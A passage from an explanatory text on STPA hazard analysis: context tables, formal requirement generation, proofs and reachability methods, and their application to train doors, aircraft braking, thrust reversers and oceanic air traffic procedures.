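The tuple allows only "Provided" and "Not Provided", although two of the four types in the ordinary procedure concern timing and duration. Thomas covers duration by treating the end of an action as a separate command, such as "stop opening doors". Early versions of STPA did not include actions that last too long. Thomas added them in 2011 after the systematic procedure revealed unsafe control actions that earlier analyses had missed.

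Many cases of "too early" are ordinary contexts. For the cargo craft at the space station, "too early" means "while its thrusters are on", a condition an astronaut can check.

Even the right action can be hazardous if it comes too late, such as opening the doors when a train has stopped in an emergency. Thomas therefore adds two columns to the table, "hazardous if too early" and "hazardous if too late". The analyst can then write the delay into the context or turn it into a timing constraint.

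Thomas presents these as alternatives, but for late commands they can give opposite results. One of the unsafe control actions on the list is opening the doors more than X seconds after the train stops in an emergency. Inverting it in the usual way produces the rule that the controller must not open the doors after X seconds, which would trap the passengers permanently if the doors had not opened by then. The correct rule is that the controller must open the doors within X seconds, just as C-3 sets a deadline for Autobrake's braking. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) uses separate types for commands that come too early, come too late, last too long or stop too soon, so a program can treat a late command differently from a forbidden one.

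### From judgements to rules

Once engineers have filled in the tables, a program can generate the rules. Thomas defines four functions, each of which is either true or false:

| Function | True if and only if |
|---|---|
| HP(H, S, CA, C) | Hazard H results when controller S gives command CA in context C |
| HNP(H, S, CA, C) | Hazard H results when S withholds CA in C |
| FP(F, S, CA, C) | S must give CA in C to achieve function F, such as letting passengers board |
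| R(S, CA, C) | S is required to give CA in C |

HP and HNP come from the tables. The programmer needs R, because the controller gives the command wherever R is true and withholds it everywhere else. Five criteria connect the functions and must hold for every hazard, function, controller, command and context. The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

| Criterion | In words |
|---|---|
| (1) HP ⇒ ¬R | Never require a command that causes a hazard |
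| (2) HNP ⇒ R | Always require a command whose absence causes a hazard |
| (3) HP ⇒ ¬HNP | Giving and withholding a command must not both be hazardous in the same context, even if the hazards differ |
| (4) FP ⇒ R | Require every command that the system needs to do its job |
| (5) HP ⇒ ¬FP | The system's job must never require a hazardous command |

Criteria (1) and (2) alone would permit a controller that never lets passengers on or off, because neither opening the doors nor keeping them closed is hazardous at an ordinary stop with nobody in the doorway. FP and criterion (4) rule out such a controller.

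An R that satisfies criteria (1), (2) and (4) exists exactly when criteria (3) and (5), which do not mention R, hold in every context. The program can then set R to true wherever some HNP or FP is true, and to false elsewhere. This satisfies (2) and (4), and it satisfies (1) because (3) and (5) guarantee that the command is not hazardous in any context where R is true. For the train doors as the thesis describes them, the result is to open the doors if the train has stopped and is either at a platform or in an emergency.

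### A fire on a moving train

If a fire breaks out while the train is moving, people may fall out if the controller opens the doors (H-2) and cannot escape if it keeps them closed (H-3). In the slides, Thomas marks both choices as hazardous, so HP is true for H-2 and HNP is true for H-3 in the same context. Criterion (1) then requires R to be false, while criterion (2) requires it to be true. No controller can meet both, and checking criterion (3) reveals this conflict before anyone tries to write one. The same check would have found the conflict over Power Off.

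Thomas resolves the conflict by assuming, in a note under the 2012 table, that passengers can move to the next car in an emergency. If they can, closed outer doors no longer trap them, so HNP becomes false and the doors can stay closed. In the thesis, Thomas adds that the brake controller can stop the train in this context, after which the doors can open. The assumption places a requirement on the rest of the train. If the door between the cars is locked, or smoke has already filled the next car, the door controller again has no safe option.

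When giving and withholding a command lead to different hazards, engineers could rank the hazards and have a program choose the lesser one. Thomas accepts this in some cases but considers it generally unacceptable to design a system that causes a hazard on purpose. Sometimes there is no obvious alternative, as in the seven of the 16 contexts for the reactor valve where something is leaking and the backup cooling is inadequate. Closing the valve cuts off the only cooling that works, and leaving it open may let contamination spread. Thomas suggests it may be best to leave the valve open for limited cooling until the operators find a solution.

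The slides contain another conflict, which Thomas does not mention. When a person is caught in the doors between stations and there is no emergency, the tables in the slides list both opening the doors and keeping them closed as hazardous. Yet the rule that Thomas gives as the method's output opens the doors whenever they are closing on a person and the train has stopped, even between stations. The 2012 report gives the same rule. Checking criterion (3) against the tables would have exposed the problem, which is a good reason to have a computer do the check.

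Each criterion applies to one command from one controller, so the criteria would not detect a context in which R requires the doors both to open and to close, or one in which two controllers give opposing commands.

### Tools that generate requirements

Thomas has the program write its results in SpecTRM-RL, a requirements language that engineers can read as a table and a computer can execute. Each column of the table lists conditions, and the controller gives the command if all the conditions in at least one column are true. For the train doors, one column could require that the train is stopped and at a platform, and another that the train is stopped and there is an emergency.

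Suo (2016), in *Tool-assisted hazard analysis and requirement generation based on STPA*, describes a tool that merges the rows of context tables and generates formal requirements from them. The tool also partly covers the blind spot by checking for conflicts between separate features, which Suo demonstrates on a road vehicle. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, in *XSTAMPP 2.0*, present software that generates the context tables and translates the refined requirements into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, or eventually, be true as a system runs. Engineers can then use a model checker, a program that explores the states of a model, to test a controller's design against the requirements.

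The tables can also help with the fourth step of STPA. Thomas points out that a program can reverse each condition in an unsafe context to list the false beliefs that might cause the unsafe control action. If the controller keeps the doors closed on somebody at a platform, it may believe that the train is moving, that the train is not at the platform or that the doorway is clear. Thomas's own list mistakenly attributes opening the doors on a moving train to the belief that the train is moving, when the dangerous belief is that it has stopped. A program that reversed the condition would have avoided this mistake. People still have to explain how a false belief could arise, for example because other fumes have overwhelmed a gas sensor. In later work on scenarios, Thomas aims to give these explanations a formal structure as well.

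### Proofs about sequences of commands

A context table deals with one moment at a time. To reason about sequences of commands, some researchers combine STPA with Event-B, a language for modelling systems and proving statements about them. An Event-B model consists of variables and the events that change them. A guard is a condition that must be true before an event can occur, and an invariant is a statement that must remain true whatever events occur.

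Colley and Butler (2013), in *A Formal, Systematic Approach to STPA using Event-B Refinement and Proof*, take the door of a washing machine as their example. Using STPA, they derive three constraints:

- The door must always be locked when there is water in the drum.
- The controller must never unlock the door until the water has fully drained.
- The controller must lock the door before it starts to fill the drum.

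Colley and Butler write the constraint on the machine's state as an invariant and the two constraints on commands as guards. They first model the door alone and then refine the model, which means adding detail while preserving what they have already proved. The refined model includes a drum that is empty, filling, filled or emptying. An automatic prover then tries to prove that every event preserves the invariant. It fails at the Unlock event because nothing in the model yet stops the controller from unlocking the door while the drum is full. When they add the guard that the drum must be empty, the proof succeeds.

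The proof connects rules about commands to a rule about outcomes by showing that no sequence of permitted events in the model can leave the door unlocked with water in the drum. The model assumes that the lock always works, so a real machine could still reach that state if its lock broke.

A guard can prevent an event but cannot make one happen. Colley and Butler therefore express the requirement to lock the door as a guard on filling, so that the drum cannot fill until the door is locked. This works because the controller also decides when to fill the drum. A guard like this could not express the requirement that Autobrake brake after landing, because the aircraft keeps rolling whether or not Autobrake commands braking.

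Event-B models also become unwieldy as analysts add requirements. In *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues encountered this problem with a system that plans joint missions for uncrewed boats, aircraft and underwater vehicles. They built the model from smaller ones, whose proven properties still hold when the models are combined.

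### Computing which actions are unsafe

If engineers have a model of how the system changes from one state to the next, a program can also apply property 9. It can use backward reachability, a standard technique in control theory, which starts from the hazardous states and works back to find every state from which the controller can no longer guarantee avoiding them.

Let f(x, u, d) be the next state when the system is in state x, the controller chooses u and the environment produces a disturbance d, such as a gust of wind. Withholding every command is one of the choices for u. Let B₀ be the set of hazardous states. The program enlarges the set step by step:

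Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ ∪ {x : for every u there is some d for which f(x, u, d) is in Bₖ}

In a system with finitely many states, the set eventually stops growing, at a final set B. From any state in B, the worst disturbances will lead to a hazard whatever the controller does. In a state outside B, a choice u is unsafe exactly when some disturbance would take the system into B, and at least one choice is always safe.

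This method can supply numbers that a context table leaves "to be determined". Suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle and can slow by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 1) = 200 metres to stop, so at that speed every state with less than 200 metres left is in B. If the controller decides once a second, withholding the brake command uses up another 20 metres, so withholding it is unsafe with less than 220 metres left.

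The calculation also shows how a conflict affects earlier states. If a train has no connecting doors between its cars, it is in B when it is moving and on fire, because every choice leads to a hazard. If a fire can start at any time, every moving train is in B too, and the only safe choice for a train at a platform is to stay there. That result is correct for the model but useless to a railway. Engineers would have to change the train, as Thomas does, or exclude some disturbances as too unlikely to consider.

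*FSTPA-I*, by Asare, Lach and Stankovic, also derives the verdicts from a model, but works forwards. The engineer specifies the system's variables, the timing of its commands and its safety constraints. The analysis then works out how the system would behave if each command were missing or mistimed, and compares that behaviour with the constraints. One example is a high-energy power source behind a door, which must be off whenever the door is not fully closed. A computer has to detect that the door has opened before it can switch the power off, so the model allows a short time limit. A Power Off command that comes after the limit is hazardous by definition. Asare and colleagues criticise the one earlier formalisation they knew of for leaving engineers to decide what counts as a hazard, as Thomas's tables do. They report that their framework identified the same hazards as earlier analyses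 of examples from the STPA literature.

Thomas agrees that software could apply property 9 if it had a complete and accurate model of every component. But engineers seldom have one early in a project, when changes are cheapest, and models of anything other than software only approximate reality. Building the model also takes the same kind of judgement as filling in a table, so an engineer who forgets that a person can get caught in a door will get wrong answers either way.

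*FASR* (2026) presents a tool that automatically looks for unsafe control actions, which it identifies as the ways a controller can depart from its expected behaviour and make the system unsafe. Carnegie Mellon University's *Formalization and Automation of STPA with Robustness (FASR)* (2025) explains that users draw the critical parts of their system in SysML, a diagram language for engineers. The tool translates the diagrams into TLA+, a language for describing systems mathematically, and analyses the result. The 2026 paper describes the identification as complete, but it can only be complete for the system as the user has drawn it. The paper demonstrates the tool on an aircraft's brake control unit and reports a study with nine users. Most of them found the tool a useful aid, and they suggested changes to suit more kinds of system.

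## Does obeying the action rules prevent the loss?

An analyst with a complete list of unsafe control actions (UCAs) still could not conclude that a system whose controllers obey every rule is safe. That conclusion depends on how actions lead to losses, which STPA describes in two steps, from action to hazard and from hazard to loss. The definition of each step refers to a worst case. Leveson and Thomas define the steps separately. The analysis below of how the steps combine uses their definitions and wheel-brake example but is not theirs.

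### Two worst cases

Each definition requires that a certain kind of environment exist. Let e stand for everything the controller does not choose, such as the weather, the state of the runway and what other people do.

- **Act to hazard:** giving or withholding a command in context c is unsafe if there is some e₁ in which this leads to a hazard.
- **Hazard to loss:** a state of the system is a hazard if there is some e₂ in which it leads to a loss.

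The two claims together do not imply that the act can cause the loss, because e₁ and e₂ may be incompatible. Suppose a chemical plant has a vent with a burner that destroys toxic gas before it escapes. Only a strong wind off the land can blow the burner out, and only a wind off the sea can carry the gas to the nearby town. Opening the vent is a UCA because it can release gas, and the release is a hazard because it can kill people. But no single wind allows both the release and the deaths.

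The two worst cases must be possible together if the analyst wants to claim that opening this vent could kill somebody, because the same course of events must lead from the action to the hazard and from the hazard to the death. To call opening the vent a UCA, the analyst only has to show that it could lead to the hazard. This weaker test is more practical because the wind can change, and gas that drifts out to sea at noon may drift back in the evening. An analyst who wanted to drop the rule about the vent would have to rule out every such sequence.

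The weaker test can also produce a rule that prevents no loss, and it can exaggerate what a UCA might cause. For example, Autobrake's failure to brake after landing leads to a sub-hazard of H-4 ("Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground"). Every UCA under H-4 is linked to all three of H-4's losses, from loss of life to dissatisfied customers, whether or not it could cause each of them. Before ranking UCAs by their losses, an analyst should check that a single course of events can lead from each UCA to each loss linked to it.

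### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Both definitions describe what can happen after a controller does something unsafe, so nothing follows from them about what happens when every controller obeys the rules. To show that obedience prevents the loss, an engineer would need a claim about all environments, but the definitions only provide claims about some.

The hazard can occur even when Autobrake obeys all six of its constraints, as one of Leveson and Thomas's wheel-brake scenarios shows. During takeoff, the brake computer (BSCU) sends no Brake command, but a hydraulic valve fails and applies the brakes anyway. The aircraft may then accelerate too slowly to take off safely. Autobrake has obeyed C-2, which forbids it to command braking during a normal takeoff, and the other five constraints apply only after landing.

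A controller can also violate a rule without a loss occurring. If Autobrake does not brake after landing, it violates C-1, but the crew may notice at once, press the pedals and stop in the normal distance.

| | No hazard | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Autobrake obeys all six constraints** | It slows the aircraft normally after landing | A failed valve applies the brakes during takeoff |
| **Autobrake breaks a constraint** | It does not brake after landing, but the crew brake in time | It does not brake after landing, and the crew react too late |

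An airline could therefore lose an aircraft despite perfect compliance, or have many violations and no accidents.

### Loss scenarios

STPA's designers did not intend the controller constraints alone to prevent every loss. The loss scenarios of the fourth step cover both the causes of unsafe control actions and the hazards that arise despite correct commands. Engineers use these scenarios to write further requirements, including ones for valves, wiring and sensors.

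A controller can act unsafely for four general reasons:

| Reason | Wheel-brake example |
|---|---|
| The controller fails | The BSCU loses power in the landing roll, so Autobrake does not command braking |
| Its control algorithm is flawed | Processing delays in the BSCU make the Brake command late |
| Another controller gives it an unsafe command | The crew switch off the BSCU before Autobrake has finished braking |
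| Its process model is wrong | The wheel speed briefly reads zero while the anti-skid function is working, so the BSCU registers the aircraft as stopped |

When the controller is a person, a flawed algorithm can be a flawed procedure. A crew may see a fault warning and leave the BSCU on because their procedures do not tell them to switch it off. An algorithm can also become inadequate as the aircraft or its use changes. Leveson and Thomas describe another common flaw, in which a controller assumes its last command worked. Autobrake might withhold the Brake command because its stored values indicate that the aircraft is already braking, although the earlier command had no effect.

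If the process model is wrong, the analyst has to find out why. "Autobrake does not brake because it has received no touchdown signal" is an unfinished scenario, since it gives an engineer nothing to fix. The signal might be missing because the wheels are skimming over a wet runway and turning too slowly, a filter delays the wheel-speed reading, a crosswind landing produces conflicting signals, or a sensor has failed. Only the last is a component failure. If the analysis covers security, an attacker might also forge or block the signal.

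Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing scenarios to a list of factors such as "wheel speed sensor failure". A list doesn't show how several factors could combine, and considering them one at a time is little different from failure modes and effects analysis.

The other kind of scenario begins with a correct command. Autobrake may send the Brake command, but a wiring error may stop it from reaching the actuator that operates the brakes. The hydraulic pressure may be too low, or an earlier command may have switched the brakes to an alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU. Even if the brakes grip the wheels as commanded, the aircraft may slide on a wet runway.

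Thomas classifies scenarios by whether the problem lies in the controller, the feedback, the path that carries the command, or the process. For problems in the command path or the process, the analyst reverses the UCA by assuming that the controller did the right thing and asking how the process could still behave as if it had not. For the Mars Polar Lander, the analyst asks how the engines could stop in the air when the thruster controller had not commanded a shutdown. Another controller might have sent the command, or the engines might have run out of fuel, and no rule for the thruster controller would prevent either.

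The fix may also be outside the controller. For the lander, Thomas suggests measures including a mechanical interlock that prevents an engine shutdown before landing, a radar altimeter to check the signals from the legs, and software that ignores very short signals.

### When the rules are enough

The action rules do imply the outcome rule if all of these assumptions hold:

1. None of the listed losses can occur without one of the listed hazards.
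2. The system starts in a safe state, meaning one from which the controllers can avoid every hazard.
3. The rules forbid every act, omission or combination of commands that could take the system out of the safe states.
4. The rules always leave the controllers something they are allowed to do.
5. The controllers obey the rules, which requires them to know in time which context they are in.
6. Commands take effect as sent, and the process does nothing dangerous by itself.
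7. The environment stays within the conditions that the analysts allowed for.

The argument is that the system starts in a safe state and, at each moment, every permitted choice keeps it in one, so it never reaches a hazard. Without a hazard, none of the listed losses can occur.

Backward reachability, which works backward from hazardous states, can satisfy assumptions 3 and 4 within its model. Obeying the action rules is then sufficient to prevent the loss in that model. It is still not necessary, because a controller can take a forbidden action without causing the loss when no disturbance occurs that would make the action dangerous.

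The failed hydraulic valve violates assumption 6. An analyst could instead treat the failure as a disturbance in the model, but then no command from Autobrake could keep the aircraft safe during takeoff. The engineers would have to add something to the design, such as a second valve that can cut off the pressure.

Assumption 3 mentions combinations because separate rules for each controller may not be enough. Suppose one computer operates the left brakes and another the right. In some situations it may be safe for both or neither to brake, but if only one does, the aircraft turns. A "must brake" or "must not brake" rule for each computer would rule out one of the safe options. A rule that permits both options has to mention what the other computer is doing.

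### Whose act is it?

The source field of a UCA names a controller for omissions as well as acts. Autobrake is the source in both "Autobrake does not provide the Brake command" and "Autobrake provides the Brake command."

Countless actions are not being taken at any moment, so the analyst has to decide whose omissions matter. The control structure shows which controllers can give the command, and the responsibilities assigned in the second step show which of them should. For example, autobrake is responsible for braking after landing and the crew for taking over if it malfunctions, so if neither brakes, both omissions matter.

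Shared authority makes this harder. Leveson and Thomas consider letting several operators abort a dangerous operation directly. Anyone who sees a problem can then act without going through a chain of command, but each operator may assume somebody else will act. Suppose five operators each have the rule "abort when the operation is unsafe". If one aborts, the other four break the rule by doing nothing, even though no further abort is needed. Adding "and nobody else has aborted" to the context solves this, but each operator then needs feedback about what the others have done. A single chain of command makes responsibilities clearer, but it can be slower and depends more on the controllers in the middle.

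Pilots may refuse an instruction from air traffic control when obeying it would endanger the flight, and Leveson and Thomas accept that this is sometimes desirable. An instruction to land on an occupied runway is still an unsafe control action, even if the pilots would notice the danger and refuse. If air traffic control gives the right instruction and the pilots ignore it, the analyst records a loss scenario in which a correct command had no effect, and examines the pilots' actions separately.

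The direction of an arrow in the control structure can also affect which controller a rule applies to. When pilots declare an emergency, air traffic control has to respond, but Leveson and Thomas classify the declaration as feedback because pilots have no authority over air traffic control. A missing command is a UCA, whereas missing feedback is a possible cause of another controller's UCA. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing commands with feedback usually makes little difference, because the fourth step covers missing feedback. The analyst would probably find the danger either way, but might assign the resulting rule to a different controller.

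### Safeguards do not excuse a UCA

Leveson and Thomas list Autobrake's failure to brake as an unsafe control action even though the crew can brake by hand at any time and might prevent the hazard. That safeguard may not work or may not be strong enough, and in an early analysis nobody may have designed it yet. They also point out that no engineer would deliberately design Autobrake to misbehave just because the crew could compensate.

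An accident can disable the safeguard meant to contain it. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2013 incident in which an aircraft's lithium-ion battery malfunctioned and produced smoke. The aircraft had valves to direct smoke out, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system operating them.

The worst case for each controller also has to include mistakes by the others for a reason that Leveson and Thomas do not give. If Autobrake did not have to brake because the crew could use the pedals, then the crew would not have to brake because Autobrake could, so neither would have to brake.

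### Naming a controller without blaming it

Tracing each unsafe act to a source can look like assigning blame, which Leveson opposes. *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop* (Thomas, 2015) presents Leveson's argument, under the heading "root cause seduction", that assuming an accident has one root cause gives people an illusion of control. They usually settle on an operator's error or a broken part and ignore the management decisions behind it. They fix the symptom, and the same accident happens again.

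In one of Thomas's examples, the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew out in flight in 1972. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and severed control cables and hydraulic lines that ran along it. The pilot, Bryce McCormick, had practised flying with only the engines and landed without any deaths. Thomas asks whether to blame the baggage handler, the pilot, the technology or the manufacturer, and what would change if we blamed the baggage handler. An airline that blamed the handler would probably retrain its baggage handlers and keep flying with the same door and floor.

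A smaller case from Leveson and Thomas shows how a source field can fit this view. The pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. An analyst could write a UCA with the pilot as its source: the pilot brakes too hard when the simulated aircraft is coming to a stop. This UCA is accurate, but the pilots were braking without a cue they would have had in a real aircraft, which dips its nose slightly as it stops. The simulator's software left out the dip, so the pilots pressed harder and for longer. Punishing them would not have solved the problem, and the best remedy was to change the software.

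Thomas warns that investigators who already know the outcome tend to attach too much importance to broken rules. A list of controller constraints could make this worse, because it makes violations easier to find. The main protection is STPA's fourth step, identifying loss scenarios. Thomas recommends asking what information an operator received, what the operator believed and why the action seemed reasonable at the time, and a good loss scenario answers these questions.

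MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, which teaches the companion method for investigating accidents, lists focusing on blame as a common trap. It adds that accidents almost always involve operator error, poor management decisions and physical design flaws. An STPA analyst can write UCAs for both the operator and the managers without choosing between them. But an organisation that stopped after the third step would have a list of controllers and what each might do wrong, with no explanation of why they would do it.

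### The dispute over likelihood

One objection to worst-case analysis is that it lists dangers without showing which are likely. Another is that it may rule out useful actions because of unlikely dangers.

Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016), in *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*, examine how STAMP, STPA and another systems method deal with uncertainty. They find that such methods may reduce surprises by improving people's understanding of a system, but conclude that decision-makers also need other approaches to deal adequately with risk.

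A worst-case rule can forbid too much if the action it forbids is useful. C-2 takes nothing useful away from an airline, because nobody wants Autobrake to brake during a normal takeoff. But under the worst-case calculation for a train that might catch fire, no train could leave the platform. Likelihood also matters when every option is hazardous, such as opening the doors of a moving train that is on fire or keeping them closed, because a worst-case analysis does not show which option is more likely to kill people.

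The main reply is that nobody has trustworthy probabilities. On the standard risk matrix, engineers rate each danger by severity and likelihood. Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, considers likelihood impossible to predict accurately. Past data describe past systems, and organisations usually build a new system because the existing ones are no longer acceptable. New systems also tend to contain much more software than old ones.

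Software is particularly difficult because its errors are design errors, not random failures. An error takes effect whenever the right conditions arise, and an identical backup contains the same error. Thomas gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose designers copied its guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had never caused a problem. Ariane 5 had a higher horizontal velocity. Its two guidance units had identical hardware and software, and the software in both halted at the same time. The $370 million rocket veered off course and was lost. Multiplying the two units' failure probabilities as if they were independent would have given a tiny number unrelated to the danger.

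Estimates for hardware can also be badly wrong. According to Leveson and Thomas, the manufacturer in the 2013 battery case had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. They also report that projects often dismiss hazards early as "marginal" or extremely unlikely, even though STPA analysts can find plausible ways for them to occur.

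These are good reasons to distrust precise probabilities for software errors, but engineers with limited time still have to decide what to fix first. Ranking UCAs only by the severity of the losses would put a very remote chance of one death ahead of a fault that damages an aircraft every month.

Some likelihoods are also easier to estimate than others. An engineer who knows that a wet runway or a strong crosswind can keep the software from detecting a touchdown can use weather records to estimate how often the flaw will matter. But somebody has to find the flaw first, and by then it may be simpler to correct the software. The failure of the hydraulic valve is better suited to a probability estimate, because engineers can test valves and record how often they fail. An STPA analyst can identify the scenario in which the failed valve applies the brakes during takeoff, and the failure rate can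 then help the designers decide whether they need a second valve.

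## How is the method used for aircraft and air traffic?

Thrust reversers turn an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft on the runway. If they deploy in flight, the crew may lose control. If they stay shut after a landing on a short or slippery runway, the aircraft may run off the end. An analyst who applies STPA to the computer that operates them gets at least two rules:

- R-1: The computer must not deploy the reversers when the aircraft is in the air.
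- R-2: The computer must deploy the reversers when the aircraft has landed and the crew command it.

### How software decides that an aircraft has landed

The two rules are compatible as written, because one applies in the air and the other on the ground. A program that looked for contexts in which giving and withholding the command are both hazardous would find none. The rules start to conflict when engineers implement them, because no sensor measures "has landed" directly. The software has to rely on measurements that usually differ between flight and ground. Leveson and Thomas mention the weight on the wheels and the wheel speed. For the Airbus A320, *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) lists a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots.

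If a proxy indicates "ground" during flight, the computer may violate R-1, and if it indicates "air" after landing, the computer will violate R-2. Requiring both signals makes false "ground" indications rarer and false "air" indications more common, while accepting either signal does the opposite. Designers have a good reason to favour R-1, since a crew without reverse thrust on the ground can still use the spoilers and wheel brakes. That reason is weaker if the spoilers and brakes depend on the same sensors.

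Thomas describes an A320 accident in which the software kept the reversers shut after landing and the pilots could not override it. The software deployed the reversers nine seconds after touchdown, but the aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, Thomas (2019) also describes a Learjet 60 that was rejecting a takeoff in South Carolina in 2008. An exploding tyre had damaged the landing gear sensors, and the computer did not carry out the pilots' commands for reverse thrust. Both accidents involved the same unsafe control action, but only the Learjet accident began with broken parts.

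### The Moscow accident

The official investigation of the 2012 Tupolev accident in Moscow gave a more complicated account than Leveson and Thomas do. According to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *TU-204 RA-64047 29.12.2012* (2013), the crew approached Vnukovo airport up to 45 km/h too fast and touched down about 950 metres along a 3,060-metre runway. The landing was soft and the crosswind was strong, so the left main landing gear leg compressed and the right one did not. A leg has to carry about 5.5 tonnes to trigger its switches. The investigators found no fault in the switches.

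Nearly everything that could stop the aircraft depended on those switches. The Committee's final report, *Окончательный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия*, sets out the conditions for the spoilers and brakes:

| Means of stopping | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic spoilers and air brakes | All four switches on the main legs triggered at once | They stayed in until the aircraft had left the runway |
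| Manual spoilers | None involving the switches | The crew did not use them |
| Wheel brakes | Two switches on one leg triggered, or both wheels on an axle turning at 150 km/h | The wheels on the compressed leg braked, but with little grip |
| Thrust reversers | Both main legs compressed at the same time | They did not deploy |

The pilots pulled the reverse lever to maximum in one movement. Under the flight manual, they should have paused at low reverse and checked that the reverser doors had moved. The doors had not moved, and the mechanical interlocks on both engines were out of adjustment, so the engines sped up and pushed the aircraft forwards. It had slowed to about 200 km/h but now accelerated to 240. The extra speed took more weight off the wheels, which made the switches even less likely to register a landing. The pilots tried maximum reverse again, with the same result.

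The aircraft left the runway 32 seconds after touchdown. The spoilers came out automatically on the rough ground beyond it, where both landing gear legs finally compressed. The aircraft then hit the slope of a ravine at about 190 km/h, killing five of the eight people on board, all of them crew.

Leveson and Thomas write that the pilots applied high engine power, but according to the Interstate Aviation Committee, the pilots commanded reverse thrust and the engines produced forward thrust. The two interlocks are therefore a partial answer to Leveson and Thomas's question, "What aircraft components failed here?"

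The accident also suggests a rule that the engines must not speed up in response to a reverse command until the reverser doors have moved. An analyst who considered only deployment would miss this rule. It applies whether or not the aircraft has landed, and a sensor can measure the position of a door. If the engines had worked this way, the aircraft would have lacked reverse thrust, but it would not have accelerated and might have stopped in time. FlightGlobal reported that test pilots in a similar Tupolev made three approaches for the investigation and stopped on the runway each time.

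Several controllers outside the cockpit also contributed. The maintenance manuals contradicted one another on how to adjust the interlocks. The Interstate Aviation Committee concluded that the organisations that replaced the engines had signed off some checks without doing them, and that doing one of these checks as written would probably have prevented the forward thrust. Another of the airline's Tupolevs had had a serious incident in Novosibirsk nine days earlier, but preventive measures came too late. An STPA control structure can include the airline and its maintenance contractors, but an analysis that covered only the flight deck would miss these omissions.

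### Passing another aircraft over an ocean

In air traffic control, the controllers work for different organisations and each has only part of the information. *Safety Assurance in NextGen* (Fleming, Spencer and colleagues, 2012) applied STPA to one new manoeuvre, the In-Trail Procedure (ITP). NextGen is the American programme to move air traffic control from ground-based to satellite-based systems.

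Over oceans, air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart by standard procedures. An aircraft that wants to climb to a more efficient altitude may have to stay where it is because another aircraft is flying at a level in between. The ITP lets it climb or descend past that aircraft, called the reference aircraft, with less separation than the usual rules require:

1. The crew use equipment on board to check that their position relative to the reference aircraft meets the ITP criteria, and then request clearance.
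2. The air traffic controller checks that both aircraft are on the same track, that they are not closing too fast, and that no other aircraft is in the way.
3. If the controller grants the clearance, the crew check the criteria again.
4. The crew carry out the manoeuvre, which ends at the new altitude or when something forces them to abandon it.

The air traffic controller never checks the distance to the reference aircraft, so the crew are responsible for that.

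Of five hazards, Fleming and colleagues concentrated on H-1, "A pair of controlled aircraft violate minimum separation standards". To find the contexts in which the manoeuvre is unsafe, an analyst needs variables that determine separation and that the crew can observe. Two are enough for a first table:

| Variable | Values | How the crew find out |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Approved, denied, not yet given, expired | Messages from air traffic control |
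| ITP criteria | Met, not met | Equipment on board |

This gives 4 × 2 = 8 contexts, and the crew may begin the manoeuvre in only one of them, when they have a current clearance and meet the criteria. The crew cannot see all the traffic, so they rely on the clearance as evidence that no other aircraft is in the way. If the air traffic controller makes a mistake, the crew can obey every rule and still come too close to another aircraft.

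The unsafe control actions that Fleming and colleagues list for the crew include executing the ITP without approval, when the criteria are not met, at the wrong climb rate or to the wrong altitude, and too early or too late. Because other aircraft keep moving, a clearance is valid only for a limited time. The value "expired" in the table uses this limit to restate "too late" as a condition that the crew can check. The unsafe control action is then executing the ITP after the clearance has expired, and the matching constraint is that the crew must not do this.

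For the train doors, inverting a late command this way gave a rule that could trap passengers permanently. The same inversion gives the right rule here because an aircraft that never starts the manoeuvre stays at its old altitude. Fleming and colleagues therefore leave the "not provided" column blank for this command.

Rules for abandoning the manoeuvre are harder to write because both continuing and abandoning it can be unsafe. The crew may continue in a dangerous situation, or they may turn back unnecessarily or without following the procedures for the region. A constraint to abandon the ITP "when it is dangerous" would leave the crew to work out during a climb which conditions are dangerous.

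### What the official analysis left out

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, had already published safety requirements for the ITP in DO-312. Its analysts took each expected step, asked how it might fail, and traced the consequences forwards. They identified six "operational hazards", such as the interruption of a manoeuvre, and used fault trees and event trees to estimate how often each would cause harm.

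Fleming and colleagues first object to DO-312's definition of an operational hazard as an event that may arise when the system is in a "faulted mode". Under this definition, the list includes harmless failures and omits dangers that arise without a failure. DO-312 classes three of its six operational hazards as having no effect on safety. One of these is the crew rejecting a clearance that does not meet the criteria, which is what the crew should do.

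They then reconstruct the list as combinations of five conditions with three values each. One condition, for example, is whether air traffic control approved the request, denied it or did not respond. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, many of them harmless or impossible. Fleming and colleagues name five that DO-312 never analysed:

- The crew execute the ITP before air traffic control has answered.
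- The crew execute it although air traffic control has refused.
- The crew do not check the criteria again before executing it.
- The crew accept a clearance but do not execute the ITP.
- Somebody evaluates the criteria incorrectly.

The first two are plainly dangerous. The fourth is odd, since the same study treats not executing the ITP as harmless. It could still be dangerous if a controller assumed that the aircraft had left its old altitude and cleared another aircraft to enter that altitude, but an analyst would have to include that situation in the context.

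DO-312 also contains numbers that are hard to defend. If an interrupted manoeuvre brings another aircraft within one nautical mile, the analysis assumes the crew has an 80% chance of seeing it and avoiding a near collision. Experts rated human errors on a scale from "very often" to "very rare", and the analysts converted "very rare" into a probability of less than one in 10,000. The collision model assumes that only instrument errors can bring the two aircraft closer than the minimum separation, which leaves out most of the ways this could happen. Every measure against human error is another procedure for the crew or controllers to follow, and the analysis does not examine why they might make the error.

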